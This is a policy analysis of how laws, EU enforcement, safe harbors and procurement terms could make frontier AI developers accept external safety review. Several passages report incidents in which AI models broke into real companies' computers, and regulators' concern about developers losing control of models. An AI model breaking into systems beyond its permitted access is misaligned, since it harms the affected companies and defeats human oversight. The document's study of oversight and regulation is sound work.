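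OpenAI's record is also consistent with the first explanation. Fortune reported in April 2026 that the company was backing a different Illinois bill, SB 3444, which would have shielded developers from liability for certain catastrophes, including those that killed or seriously injured 100 or more people. Anthropic opposed it. Lehane later called OpenAI's blanket support an oversight and said the company had never supported the liability shield. California's SB 813 ties legal protection to review more directly. SB 315 itself may help prevent stricter rules, because Lehane asks other states to keep to its core elements and leave highly technical reviews to federal experts. Jon Iwry, a fellow at the Wharton Accountable AI Lab, worried that such modest standards could become the long-term norm.

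OpenAI agreed in June to hold back GPT-5.6 because the government controlled something it wanted immediately, a public launch. Neither fear of regulation nor a duty that also binds rivals explains that decision. The government's control over a launch is the strongest of the three incentives but the least durable, since it ends once officials clear the model. Fear of regulation lasts as long as Congress seems likely to act, and at present it seems to lead developers to do little more than hire an auditor. A duty that also binds rivals is the most useful incentive for routine review because it can survive political change, but it works only once the law has passed.

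The federal bills could test developers' motives better than Illinois did. Rubio-Licht reports that OpenAI was backing the FRONTIER bill by mid-September, but this is weak evidence because that bill is the mildest of the three. The MONITOR Act would bind every frontier developer and let officials refuse to allow a release. A company that supports only the mildest bill is probably trying to avoid stricter law, but one that endorsed the MONITOR Act could hardly be doing so.

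## The EU Code of Practice: a voluntary route through binding law

The European Union's AI Act already imposes binding safety rules on frontier developers. It applies to any company that places a general-purpose model, one able to perform many different tasks, on the EU market, wherever the company is based. Stricter duties apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning those capable enough to cause large-scale harm. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the Illinois threshold. Since August 2025, providers of such models have had to test them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

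No article of the Act expressly requires developers to let outsiders test their models, and the preamble mentions independent external testing only where appropriate. A firmer rule comes from the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission published in July 2025. The Code is voluntary, but the Commission presents it as one way for providers to show that they comply with the Act. The think tank interface (2025) attributes the Code's importance to this link with binding law, which earlier international pledges such as the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments lacked.

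### The rule on external evaluation

The European Commission's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) is the part of the Code that covers models with systemic risk. Under Appendix 3.5, signatories must have qualified independent evaluators test such a model for each systemic risk before releasing it in the EU, in addition to running their own tests. The chapter names four risks that every signatory must consider: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm; loss of human control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

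Evaluators need expertise in the risk and must follow strict security and confidentiality rules. In return, signatories must give them adequate access. According to the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, this can include a model's activations and gradients (internal numbers that help researchers see how it arrives at an answer), its written reasoning, and the versions with the fewest safeguards. This is much more than the ordinary user access that was common in late 2025. But the Code does not require an audit, whereas Illinois will from 2028.

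A signatory may skip the outside evaluation in two cases. In the first, the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one that has generally gone through a full risk assessment. The new model must not create materially different ways of causing harm, score noticeably higher on quick benchmark tests, or have any known difference that would plausibly raise the risk. In the second, the signatory looked early for qualified evaluators, for example through a public call lasting 20 business days, and could not appoint any. It must then treat the missing evaluation as extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

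The exemptions apply separately for each risk. Suppose a developer releases a flagship model after outsiders have tested it for every risk, then releases a smaller version that scores lower on everything. The smaller model probably needs no new outside evaluation. If the developer later releases a new flagship that is much better at hacking but no better at biology, the developer needs outside testers for cyberattacks but may not need them for biological weapons.

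Signatories explain all this in a Model Report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. They attach the evaluators' reports where confidentiality allows, or explain why they have none. If they used an evaluator, they must also justify which one they chose.

### What a signatory gains and what a non-signatory faces

A company that signs the Code can follow one set of instructions and expect the AI Office to judge it mainly by them. According to CADE's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models*, the Commission encourages companies to adhere to the Code because it simplifies compliance and reduces paperwork. SCL's *European Commission issues guidance for general-purpose AI models under the AI Act* reports that the AI Office also promised to help providers comply, "especially Code of Practice signatories".

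A company that does not sign must show that it complies with the Act by other adequate means. In its July 2025 guidelines, the Commission suggests that such a company compare its own measures with the Code's and explain the differences. The Commission also warns non-signatories to expect more requests for information and model access, because the AI Office will know less about how those companies work. A non-signatory can still argue that its internal testing satisfies the Act without outside evaluators, and no court has yet ruled on this argument.

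Signing the Code provides limited legal certainty. The Commission can still find that a signatory has broken the Act, because the Code does not create the presumption of compliance that official European standards will create once they exist. A signature may reduce the fine, since the Commission must consider a company's commitments under the Code when it sets one.

External evaluation comes as part of a package, which makes consent easier to obtain. Suppose, for illustration, that signing saves a company $20 million in legal work and correspondence with regulators, and outside evaluation costs it $5 million. The company signs even if its managers see no value in outside evaluation and would have refused it as a separate request. Once it has the benefits of signing, the company may use exemptions from evaluation wherever it can, because each one saves it money.

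### Who signed and who refused

Most of the relevant providers have signed the Code, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral all accepted it in full by the start of August 2025. Google signed with reservations, as its president of global affairs, Kent Walker, worried about slower approvals and requirements that might expose trade secrets. The same risks of delay and leaks make developers wary of external review generally.

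xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. It supported the work on safety but called other parts of the Act and the Code harmful to innovation, and the copyright provisions an overreach. This partial signature makes no difference to external evaluation, because xAI accepted the one chapter that requires it. For transparency and copyright, xAI has to show compliance in some other way.

Meta refused to sign any of the Code. Joel Kaplan, its chief global affairs officer, said in July 2025 that the Code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the Act. He did not single out external evaluation, but the Act's articles never expressly require it, which gives his second complaint some basis. Meta nevertheless signed the White House Accord, which also calls for an external auditor but is not legally binding. It may therefore object less to outside reviewers than to a regulator's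 power to enforce their access.

### The AI Office's powers and fines

For the first year, the AI Office could ask questions but could not punish anyone for refusing to answer. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand information, get access to models, require a company to reduce a risk, and have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. The Digital Omnibus, which amended the Act in July 2026, postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems but not these powers. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026), writing after the amendments took effect, lists the same powers and maximum fine as before, and notes that older models have until August 2027 to comply.

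The Commission can evaluate a model itself, or appoint outside experts to do so, if a company's information is insufficient or a systemic risk needs investigation. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) details these powers, which go well beyond what any voluntary evaluator has obtained. The Commission may ask for source code, model weights and every level of access that the company's own employees have. It may also order the company to switch off logging, so that the developer cannot watch what the evaluators try.

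| | Outside evaluation under the Code | Evaluation by the AI Office |
|---|---|---|
| What prompts it | A new release, unless an exemption applies | Insufficient information or a possible systemic risk |
| Who picks the evaluator | The developer, which must justify its choice | The Commission; the developer may raise concerns |
| Access | Enough for the tests, including internal signals and versions with few safeguards | Up to everything the developer's employees can use |
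| If the developer refuses | It must explain itself in the Model Report | It risks a fine |

The Commission may fine a provider up to 3% of its annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. According to the European Union's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, the grounds include breaking the Act, giving misleading information, ignoring an order to reduce a risk and denying access for an evaluation. The provider must have acted intentionally or negligently. The €15 million limit is the higher of the two only for companies with turnover below €500 million.

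For a company with turnover of $50 billion, the maximum fine is $1.5 billion, 500 times the largest penalty for a single violation in Illinois. Even a small chance of such a fine can change a company's decision. In the earlier invented example, a 2.4% chance of the maximum fine would outweigh the cost of the $35 million review, and a chance just above 7% would outweigh the cost of the $105 million one. Regulators rarely impose the maximum, so in practice the chance of being fined would need to be higher.

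Losing the European market could cost a developer more than the fine. If a fifth of the same company's turnover came from the EU, a complete withdrawal would cost it about $27 million in sales a day, and the loss would exceed the maximum fine after 55 days. Under the implementing regulation, the Commission may keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings if there is an urgent risk of serious damage and initial evidence that the provider has broken the Act. This resembles the power that made OpenAI agree to hold back GPT-5.6, except that the EU's version has written conditions.

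The penalties apply most clearly to a company that obstructs the AI Office. Skipping the Code's outside evaluation is not a separate offence, so to penalise a developer for it, the Commission would have to show that the developer's risk assessment fell short of the Act without that evaluation.

### What the AI Office has done since August 2026

The AI Office prefers to begin with informal discussions of a company's practices, which it calls technical compliance dialogues. Companies cooperated unevenly in that first year. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported that OpenAI gave the Commission access to a new model before the formal powers began, while officials were still pressing for access to Anthropic's Mythos. Anthropic had signed the Code, so signing evidently did not guarantee that the Commission itself could test a company's model.

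The first formal requests for information went out on 24 August. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their safety duties. One subject was external review. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, told Euractiv in *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* that officials wanted to know how much access developers give outside evaluators and what they do with outsiders' safety recommendations. She would not name the recipients, but said some providers had received no request because the Commission had already worked closely with them for months.

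These questions matter because they oblige a company to describe its outside evaluations to a regulator that can penalise a false answer. The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) describes them as a preliminary step before a possible formal investigation, so any penalty is still a long way off. More than 30 companies received requests, though Euractiv reports that the questions to this larger group were about copyright.

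The break-ins that led to the White House Accord also made the Commission's tone harsher. On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told AI providers to get their house in order and said the Commission could recall a model in extreme cases. In *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, Cornelißen (2026) thought this was the first time the Commission had publicly raised a recall over specific incidents. In October, the Commission called a special meeting of its scientific panel of independent experts to discuss how developers lose control of models.

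Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) then revealed that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), both had volunteered documents about the incidents, but the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests. Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026) reports that the Commission followed up in November by asking both companies how many incidents had occurred, how they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since.

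Some lawyers argue that the Act does not cover the incidents because they happened during testing, and the investigation may fail on that point. The amended text, in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, but the exclusion does not cover "testing in real world conditions". A model that breaks into a real company's computers is clearly acting outside the laboratory. However, the Act's rules for real-world testing describe planned trials with consenting participants, so they fit an accident poorly. If the lawyers are right, the AI Office has little power over models that a company uses only internally, and cannot make outside evaluation of them routine.

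Staffing is another constraint. The unit that would evaluate models had 36 people in July (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*), though Fortune (2026) reported that the AI Office was taking on 38 more. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites the policy organisation Pour Demain's recommendation that at least 160 staff supervise general-purpose models by 2030. A small team can read Model Reports and ask good questions, but it could probably run only a few full evaluations a year.

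Meta does not appear to have suffered any consequences so far for refusing to sign the Code. The Commission has announced no fine against it, and the two companies known to be under investigation are both signatories. The comparison is not entirely fair, because the investigation concerns particular incidents and not the Code. Non-signatories may also be answering more questions in private, as the Commission warned in its guidelines. The one well-known formal case against a company linked to a partial signatory falls under a different law. In January 2026 the Commission used the Digital Services Act to open an investigation into X, Elon Musk's social network, over sexual images made with xAI's Grok, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). For now, a developer considering leaving the Code has only the warning about more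 questions to weigh against the work it would save.

### Evidence that the evaluations take place

Outsiders cannot easily tell whether signatories follow Appendix 3.5. The Model Reports go to the AI Office, and signatories publish summaries only when needed to reduce risks, as the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* explains. They need not publish a summary for a model that counts as similarly safe or safer.

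The best public substitute is the system card, a document about testing and safety that developers release with a model. OpenAI launched GPT-5 five days after the Act's duties began in August 2025, and the model's system card described tests by METR and Apollo Research. Anthropic's card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, released that September, described tests by the UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research. Google has also reported outside testing of its main models.

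These documents are good evidence that outside evaluation happened, but weak evidence that the Code caused it, because OpenAI and Anthropic were working with outside testers before the Code existed. Stronger evidence would be a developer that first used outside evaluators after signing, or one that allowed a longer or deeper evaluation than it had before. The answers to the AI Office's August questions should contain this information, but the Commission has not published them.

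### Objections to the rule

The exemptions could cover so many models that the rule has little effect. This risk seems small for the most capable models, because a new flagship usually scores higher than the old one and so cannot count as similarly safe. The exemption is harder to defend for models that are equally capable but behave differently. Quick benchmarks measure what a model can do, but the summer's break-ins arose from how models used abilities their developers already knew about. The company must also consider any known difference that might raise the risk. But outside evaluators are most useful for finding differences the company does not know about, and under this exemption no outside evaluator looks for them.

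The second exemption is easier to misuse. A developer could offer evaluators a low fee, a short deadline and onerous confidentiality terms, then report that nobody suitable had come forward. The requirement to search early makes this harder, and the AI Office can ask to see the correspondence. A developer that repeatedly found no evaluators while its rivals found several would also need to explain the difference.

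The developer also picks the evaluator, so it can favour one that is friendly or undemanding. The Code requires the developer to justify its choice to the AI Office on the basis of the evaluator's qualifications. This should exclude incompetent evaluators, but it does less to exclude lenient ones, who may be highly qualified.

If the AI Office appointed evaluators itself, developers would no longer control the choice, but the shortage of qualified people would remain. Before appointing an expert, the Commission has to consider the expert's contracts with any model provider over at least the previous 12 months. Organisations that know frontier models well have usually gained that knowledge by working with developers. The regulation does not automatically bar them, but a strict reading could exclude much of the field. The Commission can draw on the 60 members of its scientific panel, most of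 whom are academics, and may keep a standing list of other experts. Steady demand from signatories could also increase the supply of evaluators, provided that companies do not use the shortage as a reason to avoid buying evaluations.

The drafters have mostly defended the chapter as a whole. In a statement hosted by the Future of Life Institute, they acknowledge difficult trade-offs and legal constraints but call the chapter "the best framework of its kind in the world" and a possible starting point for global standards. The legal constraint is serious because a code that explains how to comply with the Act cannot freely add duties that the Act lacks, and Meta already complained that this one did. A rule with no exemptions might also have driven away more developers, and a company outside the Code has no specific duty to use outside evaluators.

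Three policy organisations made a broader criticism in an open letter in November 2026. As Uuk summarises it, the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, so the EU should build the capacity to verify claims such as those about computing power and test results. External evaluation was supposed to provide part of that verification, but it can do so only if the AI Office checks who carried it out and what they saw.

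### The Code and the four tests of routine review

The Code handles the timing of evaluations reasonably well. Each significant release is accompanied by an evaluation, and outside evaluators should also have free access to a signatory's most capable models after release. The developer controls the timing only by deciding when to release a model. The main gap is internal models, since a company that delays a public launch can also delay the evaluation.

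The developer only partly controls the scope of the review. The Code fixes the four risks and sets a minimum standard for access, so a signatory cannot comply by testing only the risk on which its model looks best. The company and its evaluator still negotiate the methods, the time available and the versions tested. A determined evaluator may secure a thorough review under these terms, but they do not require one.

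The Code's clearest failure is that it requires too little publication. The AI Office sees the Model Report, while customers, investors and the public may see a short summary or nothing. The Illinois law is stricter about publication. The reports' confidentiality would matter less if the AI Office regularly published its conclusions about whether signatories had followed Appendix 3.5, which it could do without revealing their secrets.

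A developer that refuses external review risks large fines on paper, but the risk in practice is uncertain. There is no automatic penalty for a company that declines to sign the Code or for a signatory that claims an exemption. Large fines become a realistic threat only when the AI Office asks for information or access and does not get it. Since the August requests, a developer could also be fined over external evaluation, because giving a misleading answer about its evaluators now breaks the Act. If a developer truthfully answers that it had no external evaluators, the AI Office can decide whether to send its own.

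## Legal protection in exchange for review

Fines make it more expensive for a developer to refuse review. A government can also make it cheaper to agree by limiting what a reviewed company may have to pay if its model later injures someone. This is a safe harbor, a legal rule that protects anyone who meets a stated condition. California came close to offering one to AI developers. SB 813 would originally have given certified developers immunity, but after almost 18 months in the legislature it became law in September 2026 without that provision.

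### Forms of protection

An affirmative defense is the most generous form of legal protection for the company. Even if the injured person proves that the company was careless, the company can still win by showing that it met the condition, which is easy to do with a certificate.

A rebuttable presumption of reasonable care is a weaker form of protection. The court assumes that a certified company was careful unless the injured person overturns that assumption with evidence. In an ordinary negligence case the injured person must prove carelessness anyway, so the presumption may change little in law. Its value is mostly practical, because it affects how a jury regards the certificate and what the two sides expect in settlement talks. It may not help if the court asks whether a product was defective instead of whether its maker took care.

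Governments can also reduce the fine for a violation that a company finds itself, reports promptly and fixes, though anyone the company injured can still sue. This rewards the company for finding faults, whereas a defense or a presumption rewards it when a review finds none.

Safe harbors for researchers instead protect the people who test a model from the company that made it. Developers' terms of service often forbid the kind of probing that exposes safety faults, and researchers who try it risk losing their accounts or being sued. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) calls on developers to promise not to sue or suspend people who test models in good faith. Such a promise puts little burden on a developer and could bring in many more testers. But it doesn't give them access to unreleased models or internal documents, so it cannot replace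 external review.

### How SB 813 lost its liability protection

SB 813 covered how long occupational therapists must keep their records until its author, Senator Jerry McNerney, replaced the whole text in March 2025, according to the legislative history in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). The new version required the attorney general to designate private "multistakeholder regulatory organizations" (MROs), which would certify AI models and applications. If a certified model caused personal injury or property damage, certification would be an affirmative defense against any claim except one for intentional misconduct.

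Fathom, an AI safety non-profit, sponsored the bill. Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025) reports that Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, helped devise the idea. Supporters argued that expert private bodies could update their standards faster than a government agency, and that companies would volunteer if certification lowered their legal risk. Fathom also had an interest of its own, having told legislators that it was one of only a handful of organisations with the expertise to become an MRO.

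Staff of the California Senate Judiciary Committee were unconvinced. Their analysis for an April 2025 hearing, *SB 813 (McNerney)*, calls the defense an "immunity shield". They imagined a company that notices serious faults in the certified software that drives its cars, sends the cars out anyway and kills a pedestrian. The family could recover nothing from the company or the software's developer. Staff also objected that the defense would discourage companies from examining certified models closely, since what they learned might make a later injury look intentional. And because MROs would compete for clients, they would have a reason to lower their standards.

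Consumer Attorneys of California, which represents lawyers who sue on behalf of injured people, objected that courts can already consider whether a company followed good independent standards. It argued that a statutory defense would therefore matter most when the standards were poor, which is when injured people most need to be able to sue.

Business groups also opposed the bill, for other reasons. The California Chamber of Commerce complained of undefined terms such as "heightened care" and doubted that the attorney general had the technical knowledge to choose MROs. TechNet preferred existing standards bodies. The committee listed Fathom and 21 individuals in support, but no AI developer, although developers stood to gain from the protection.

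McNerney agreed to replace the defense with a rebuttable presumption that applied only to developers, and the committee approved the bill 10–0. The Senate's appropriations committee held the bill back in May 2025. In October, Fathom's co-founder Andrew Freedman told Axios that a refined bill would offer a different type of legal protection, but the January 2026 version offered none.

| Version | Who reviews | Legal effect of a review |
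|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | MRO chosen by the attorney general | Affirmative defense, except for intentional misconduct |
| May 2025 | MRO chosen by the attorney general | Presumption that the developer took reasonable care |
| January 2026 | Independent verification organization (IVO) chosen by a new state commission | None stated |
| July 2026 | Auditors and IVOs applying the commission's standards | A court may consider the audit, but it does not decide the case |
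| September 2026 (enacted) | IVO chosen by the Government Operations Agency | Same as in July |

The changing list of opponents suggests why the legal protection was dropped. Consumer lawyers, children's advocates and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, still opposed the bill in January 2026. By July, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) listed only business groups against it. McNerney had probably concluded that the bill could pass only without a liability shield. TechNet pointed out the resulting gap in January, when it complained that the scheme "lacks clear incentives".

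The new commission was also dropped. It would have written two tiers of safety standards, and the Assembly's appropriations staff expected it to cost tens of millions of dollars to run. Amendments in August gave a smaller role to an existing agency instead. The Assembly passed the amended bill 67–6, the Senate accepted it with no votes against, and Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 9 September.

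### What the enacted law requires

SB 813 takes effect on 1 January 2027, and most of its duties fall on the state's Government Operations Agency. By 1 January 2028 the agency must:

- decide what an organisation has to submit when it applies to become an IVO;
- set and publish criteria for designating IVOs, covering at least their methods, technical staff, conflicts of interest and independence from the companies they assess;
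- write procedures for suspending an IVO or ending its designation, for example after misleading statements or lapses in cybersecurity.

An IVO may charge a developer market rates, but the fee cannot depend on the result. The agency must consult working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. It has no deadline for designating the first IVO.

The law does not require any developer to hire an IVO, so it sets no schedule or scope for reviews. Each IVO must report annually to the agency and the legislature, but only on its own methods, governance, funding and application details. The 2025 versions required much more, including the combined results of certification, the repairs MROs had ordered and whether developers had made them.

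All that remains of the safe harbor is one sentence about lawsuits over harm from AI. Under it, the fact that an audit took place under a standard identified through the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. A developer can use the audit to show that it took care, though an injured person can presumably use a damning audit against it. The Business Software Alliance, the only opponent still on record at the final vote, feared that the sentence would make voluntary audits "a de facto expectation". If that happens, a jury may start to wonder why a company had no audit, and refusing one will carry a small risk that it does not carry now.

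Anthropic supported the final bill, which gave it almost no protection in court. In June 2026 it had already proposed that the law require developers to engage independent evaluators, who would see unredacted risk reports and publish their own assessments. So at least one frontier developer does not insist on legal protection in exchange for review. But Anthropic may expect better results from review than its rivals do, and the companies that expect worse results need the most persuading.

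The law mainly helps to increase the supply of reviewers. The Assembly committee's staff list several California bills that lost their audit requirements and suggest that the main obstacle was the lack of rules about who may audit and to what standard. SB 813 begins to provide those rules, along with a companion law that creates a state registry of AI auditors, described in StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). California's criteria are due on the day the Illinois audit duty begins, so they may come too late to help companies choose their first auditors in Illinois. They may be ready before the deadline, however, because an executive order that Newsom signed on 18 September speeds up the work, according to Fathom (2026).

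Newsom may also be losing interest in voluntary review. In November his office announced next steps on "mandatory safety standards and oversight" in *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026). If the state requires review, it has less need to offer developers legal protection in exchange for it.

### What protection is worth to a developer

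Suppose that a developer faces a 1% chance each year of an accident that causes $2 billion in damages, and a 50% chance that a court would hold it liable. All the figures in this example are invented. Its expected cost is

1% × $2 billion × 50% = **$10 million a year**.

If a presumption of reasonable care cuts the chance of liability to 30%, the expected cost falls from $10 million a year to $6 million. The protection is therefore worth $4 million a year, which easily covers the fee for an audit at either of the two lower assurance levels.

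But the developer cannot know beforehand that it will pass. Suppose the review has a 40% chance of an adverse finding, which would raise the chance of liability to 70% because the injured person could show that the developer knew of the danger. The average chance of liability is then (60% × 30%) + (40% × 70%) = 46%, so the expected cost is $9.2 million and the saving falls to $0.8 million. At the prices Brundage and colleagues estimate, that would still cover an audit at AAL-1 but not one at AAL-2. If the chance of an adverse finding reached 50%, the saving would disappear.

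This kind of safe harbor therefore attracts companies that expect to pass review and deters those with problems a reviewer could find. It also strengthens the existing incentive to choose a lenient reviewer.

The presumption in the May 2025 version of SB 813 might not have cut the chance of liability by as much as the 20 percentage points assumed in the example, because any admissible evidence that the court found contrary to it would have been enough to rebut it. Even a $4 million saving is less than the cost of one day's delay in the earlier example of a large developer. Legal protection could help to pay for a review that runs alongside development, but that company would not postpone a release to get it.

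Legal protection is also worth less to a developer in the worst accidents. A company cannot pay more than it owns, so bankruptcy already limits its losses when damages exceed its assets. In those cases, a safe harbor only determines whether victims receive partial compensation or none.

### Confidential findings

Companies care so much about who may read a reviewer's report because disclosure can raise their chance of liability. If the adverse finding stayed secret, the developer would lose the presumption but the other side could not use the finding, so the chance of liability would return to 50% instead of rising to 70%. The table compares this with what happens if the company repairs the fault, assuming a repair halves the chance of an accident and costs nothing.

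| Review with a 40% chance of an adverse finding | Expected liability per year | Saving compared with no review |
|---|---|---|
| Injured people can use the finding | $9.2m | $0.8m |
| The finding stays confidential | $7.6m | $2.4m |
| Injured people can use the finding, but the company repairs the fault | $6.4m | $3.6m |
| The company repairs the fault and then receives the presumption | $4.8m | $5.2m |

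Confidentiality is worth $1.6 million a year to the developer, all of it money that people injured by its model would have won in court if they had had the report. Confidentiality also keeps the reviewer's warning from the public, so customers continue to rely on a model that the reviewer thought unsafe, and other developers do not learn to look for the same fault.

On these figures, repair leaves even the company better off than secrecy does, because it prevents some of the loss instead of only moving it to someone else. Real repairs cost money, so repair will not always be the better choice, but a legislature that wants to make review less frightening would do well to reward repair first.

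The usual reasons for keeping a review confidential are to encourage candid interviews and protect security, and neither requires keeping the reviewer's conclusion secret. A law could keep interview notes and technical details out of court while requiring the conclusion to be published. The largest developers will have to publish the conclusions of their reviews anyway once the Illinois audits begin.

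### Evidence from environmental law

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has offered lower penalties for self-reported violations since 1995. A company that finds a violation through its own systematic checks must report it within 21 days and normally correct it within 60. If it also meets the EPA's other conditions, it avoids the part of the fine that reflects the seriousness of the violation. If it found the violation in some other way, that part falls by 75%. The EPA can still recover whatever the company gained by breaking the rules, and repeat violations and those that cause serious harm don't qualify for lower penalties.

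*Coerced Confessions* (Short and Toffel, 2008) found that facilities were more likely to report themselves under this policy if regulators had recently taken enforcement measures against them, and if they had immunity from prosecution for what they disclosed. This suggests that leniency works best when a company already expects to be caught. Frontier developers in the United States have much less reason to expect that.

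*Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (2011), by the same researchers, examines what happened afterwards. Facilities that reported violations and committed to self-policing improved their compliance and environmental performance, while regulators shifted their attention elsewhere. This is encouraging, but the facilities that volunteered may be the ones that would have improved anyway.

Pfaff and Sanchirico (2004) are more sceptical in *Big Field, Small Potatoes*. They compared violations that companies had reported themselves with those the EPA had found by ordinary means, and found that the self-reported ones were typically minor, often failures to file or keep records. An AI developer with the same incentive might report a late document but not a dangerous capability.

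In the 1990s, many US states went further than the EPA by passing audit-privilege laws, which keep a company's environmental audits out of court, or by waiving penalties for violations that companies disclosed. The EPA opposed the privilege laws because they can hide evidence of violations. *Do environmental audits improve long-term compliance?* (Evans, Liu and Stafford, 2011) studied manufacturers in Michigan, a state with such protections, and found no significant long-term improvement in compliance with hazardous-waste rules among the facilities that audited themselves.

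All these programmes cover companies' checks on themselves, mostly for small, frequent violations with known penalties. External review of AI is more independent, but the accidents that matter most are rare, so a developer may go years without learning whether its legal protection was worth having.

### Evidence from cybersecurity

Ohio's Data Protection Act of 2018 is closer to the first version of SB 813. It gives a business an affirmative defense when someone sues over a data breach and blames poor security. To qualify, the business must have and follow a written security programme that reasonably conforms to a recognised framework, such as the one published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. When the framework changes, the business has a year to update its programme.

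The law does not require an outside audit, but it gives companies a reason to buy one. A company has to prove its compliance after a breach, to a court that knows its security failed, and cannot be sure beforehand that the defense will succeed. An independent review before the breach would make the defense more predictable.

Other states have copied the idea, but the amount of protection varies. Connecticut's 2021 law blocks only punitive damages, the extra sums that courts award to punish a defendant, so victims can still recover their losses. Florida's governor vetoed a bill offering broader protection in 2024, partly out of concern that it might leave consumers' data less secure. There is little good evidence on whether these laws prevent breaches. Large companies operate in many states and follow the same frameworks for other reasons, so the effect of any one state's law is hard to isolate.

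### Paper compliance and revocable protection

Critics fear that a safe harbor rewards paperwork rather than safety. A company can write an excellent security programme and then fail to follow it, or prepare a model for a known set of tests. The danger is greater in AI because the tests are immature. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) notes that evaluations that reliably measure what assessors intend are still notoriously difficult to build. The Center's companion article, *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, warns that a badly built system could "do more to protect AI companies than people".

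Defenders of safe harbors can reply that protection can be temporary and conditional. Under early versions of SB 813, an MRO would have had to withdraw certification from models that no longer met the MRO's requirements. An MRO's designation would have expired after three years, and the attorney general could have revoked it sooner, for instance if a model the MRO had certified caused significant harm. The threat of losing its designation would have given an MRO a reason to be strict, which partly answers the worry about a race to the bottom.

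But the bill penalized the wrong party. If a certified model caused a disaster, the MRO might lose its designation while the developer kept its defense. A coalition of consumer and children's groups also pointed out that a developer would remain protected even after its MRO had begun to withdraw the certificate, because the defense required only that the model be certified at the time of the injury. Judiciary staff doubted that the attorney general could monitor the MROs closely enough to know when to act.

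The protection would be better if its conditions bound the developer. It could cover only the risks the reviewer examined, lapse if the model changes substantially or the company misses a repair deadline, and not apply at all if the company misled the reviewer. The EPA's policy already works somewhat like this, in that it sets deadlines and excludes repeat violations.

Each condition makes the protection less certain and so less attractive. In the example, an unconditional presumption saves a developer that is sure of passing its review $4 million a year. If the developer thinks there is a one-in-four chance of losing the presumption before an accident, the expected saving falls to $3 million. That $1 million is a modest amount for the public to ask a developer to give up, and a developer that finds it too much probably doubts that it can meet the conditions.

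## Government purchasing conditions

Government agencies that buy AI can refuse to pay for a model that nobody outside the company has reviewed. They can usually add this condition to their contracts without new legislation. A developer can still decline the review, but it then loses the sale.

### How a condition of sale works

Suppose an agency wants every frontier model it buys to have passed an external safety review. It would need to take five steps:

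1. The agency puts a clause in the invitation to bid and in the contract itself. The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts on behalf of other federal agencies, took this approach in its first draft of an AI clause. GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) would have obliged contracting officers to insert the clause whenever they bought AI.
2. The bidder supplies evidence, which could be anything from a signed statement to the reviewer's full report.
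3. Someone checks the evidence before the agency awards the contract. This can be the agency's own staff or an assessor that the government has accredited. If nobody does it, the agency is relying on self-attestation, meaning the supplier's word.
4. The supplier reports important changes and renews the evidence at fixed intervals.
5. If the evidence is false, the government ends the contract and tries to recover its money.

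Under the False Claims Act, the government can recover three times its loss from a company that lied to get federal money, plus a penalty for each false claim. An employee who knows of the lie can start the case and keep part of the proceeds. If a developer received $100 million after lying about a review, and the government could show that it got nothing of value in return, the damages could reach $300 million, compared with a maximum fine of $3 million for a single violation of the Illinois audit law.

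The Act covers only false statements, so a developer that truthfully reports a shallow review is not liable under it. The false statement must also have mattered to the government's decision to pay. The Supreme Court held in 2016 that if officials knew a supplier had broken a requirement and paid anyway, this is strong evidence that the requirement did not matter. An agency that knowingly pays despite missing reviews therefore makes it harder to sue later over false statements about reviews.

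### What US agencies ask of AI suppliers

GSA's final clause took effect on 19 October 2026. It covers contracts to buy a large language model, or a product built around one, that will handle government data. According to *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026), the government may run automated tests for safety, truthfulness, bias and anything else it chooses, and may suspend use of the model at any time. The supplier has seven days to report a material change that weakens the model's safety guardrails.

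The supplier must also report a material violation of the clause within 72 hours and collect signed statements from its subcontractors, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. The clause overrides the supplier's terms of service where the two conflict.

None of these conditions requires an outside reviewer. The agency has the right to test but doesn't have to use it. The duty to report weaker guardrails is more useful, but the supplier decides whether a change is large enough to report.

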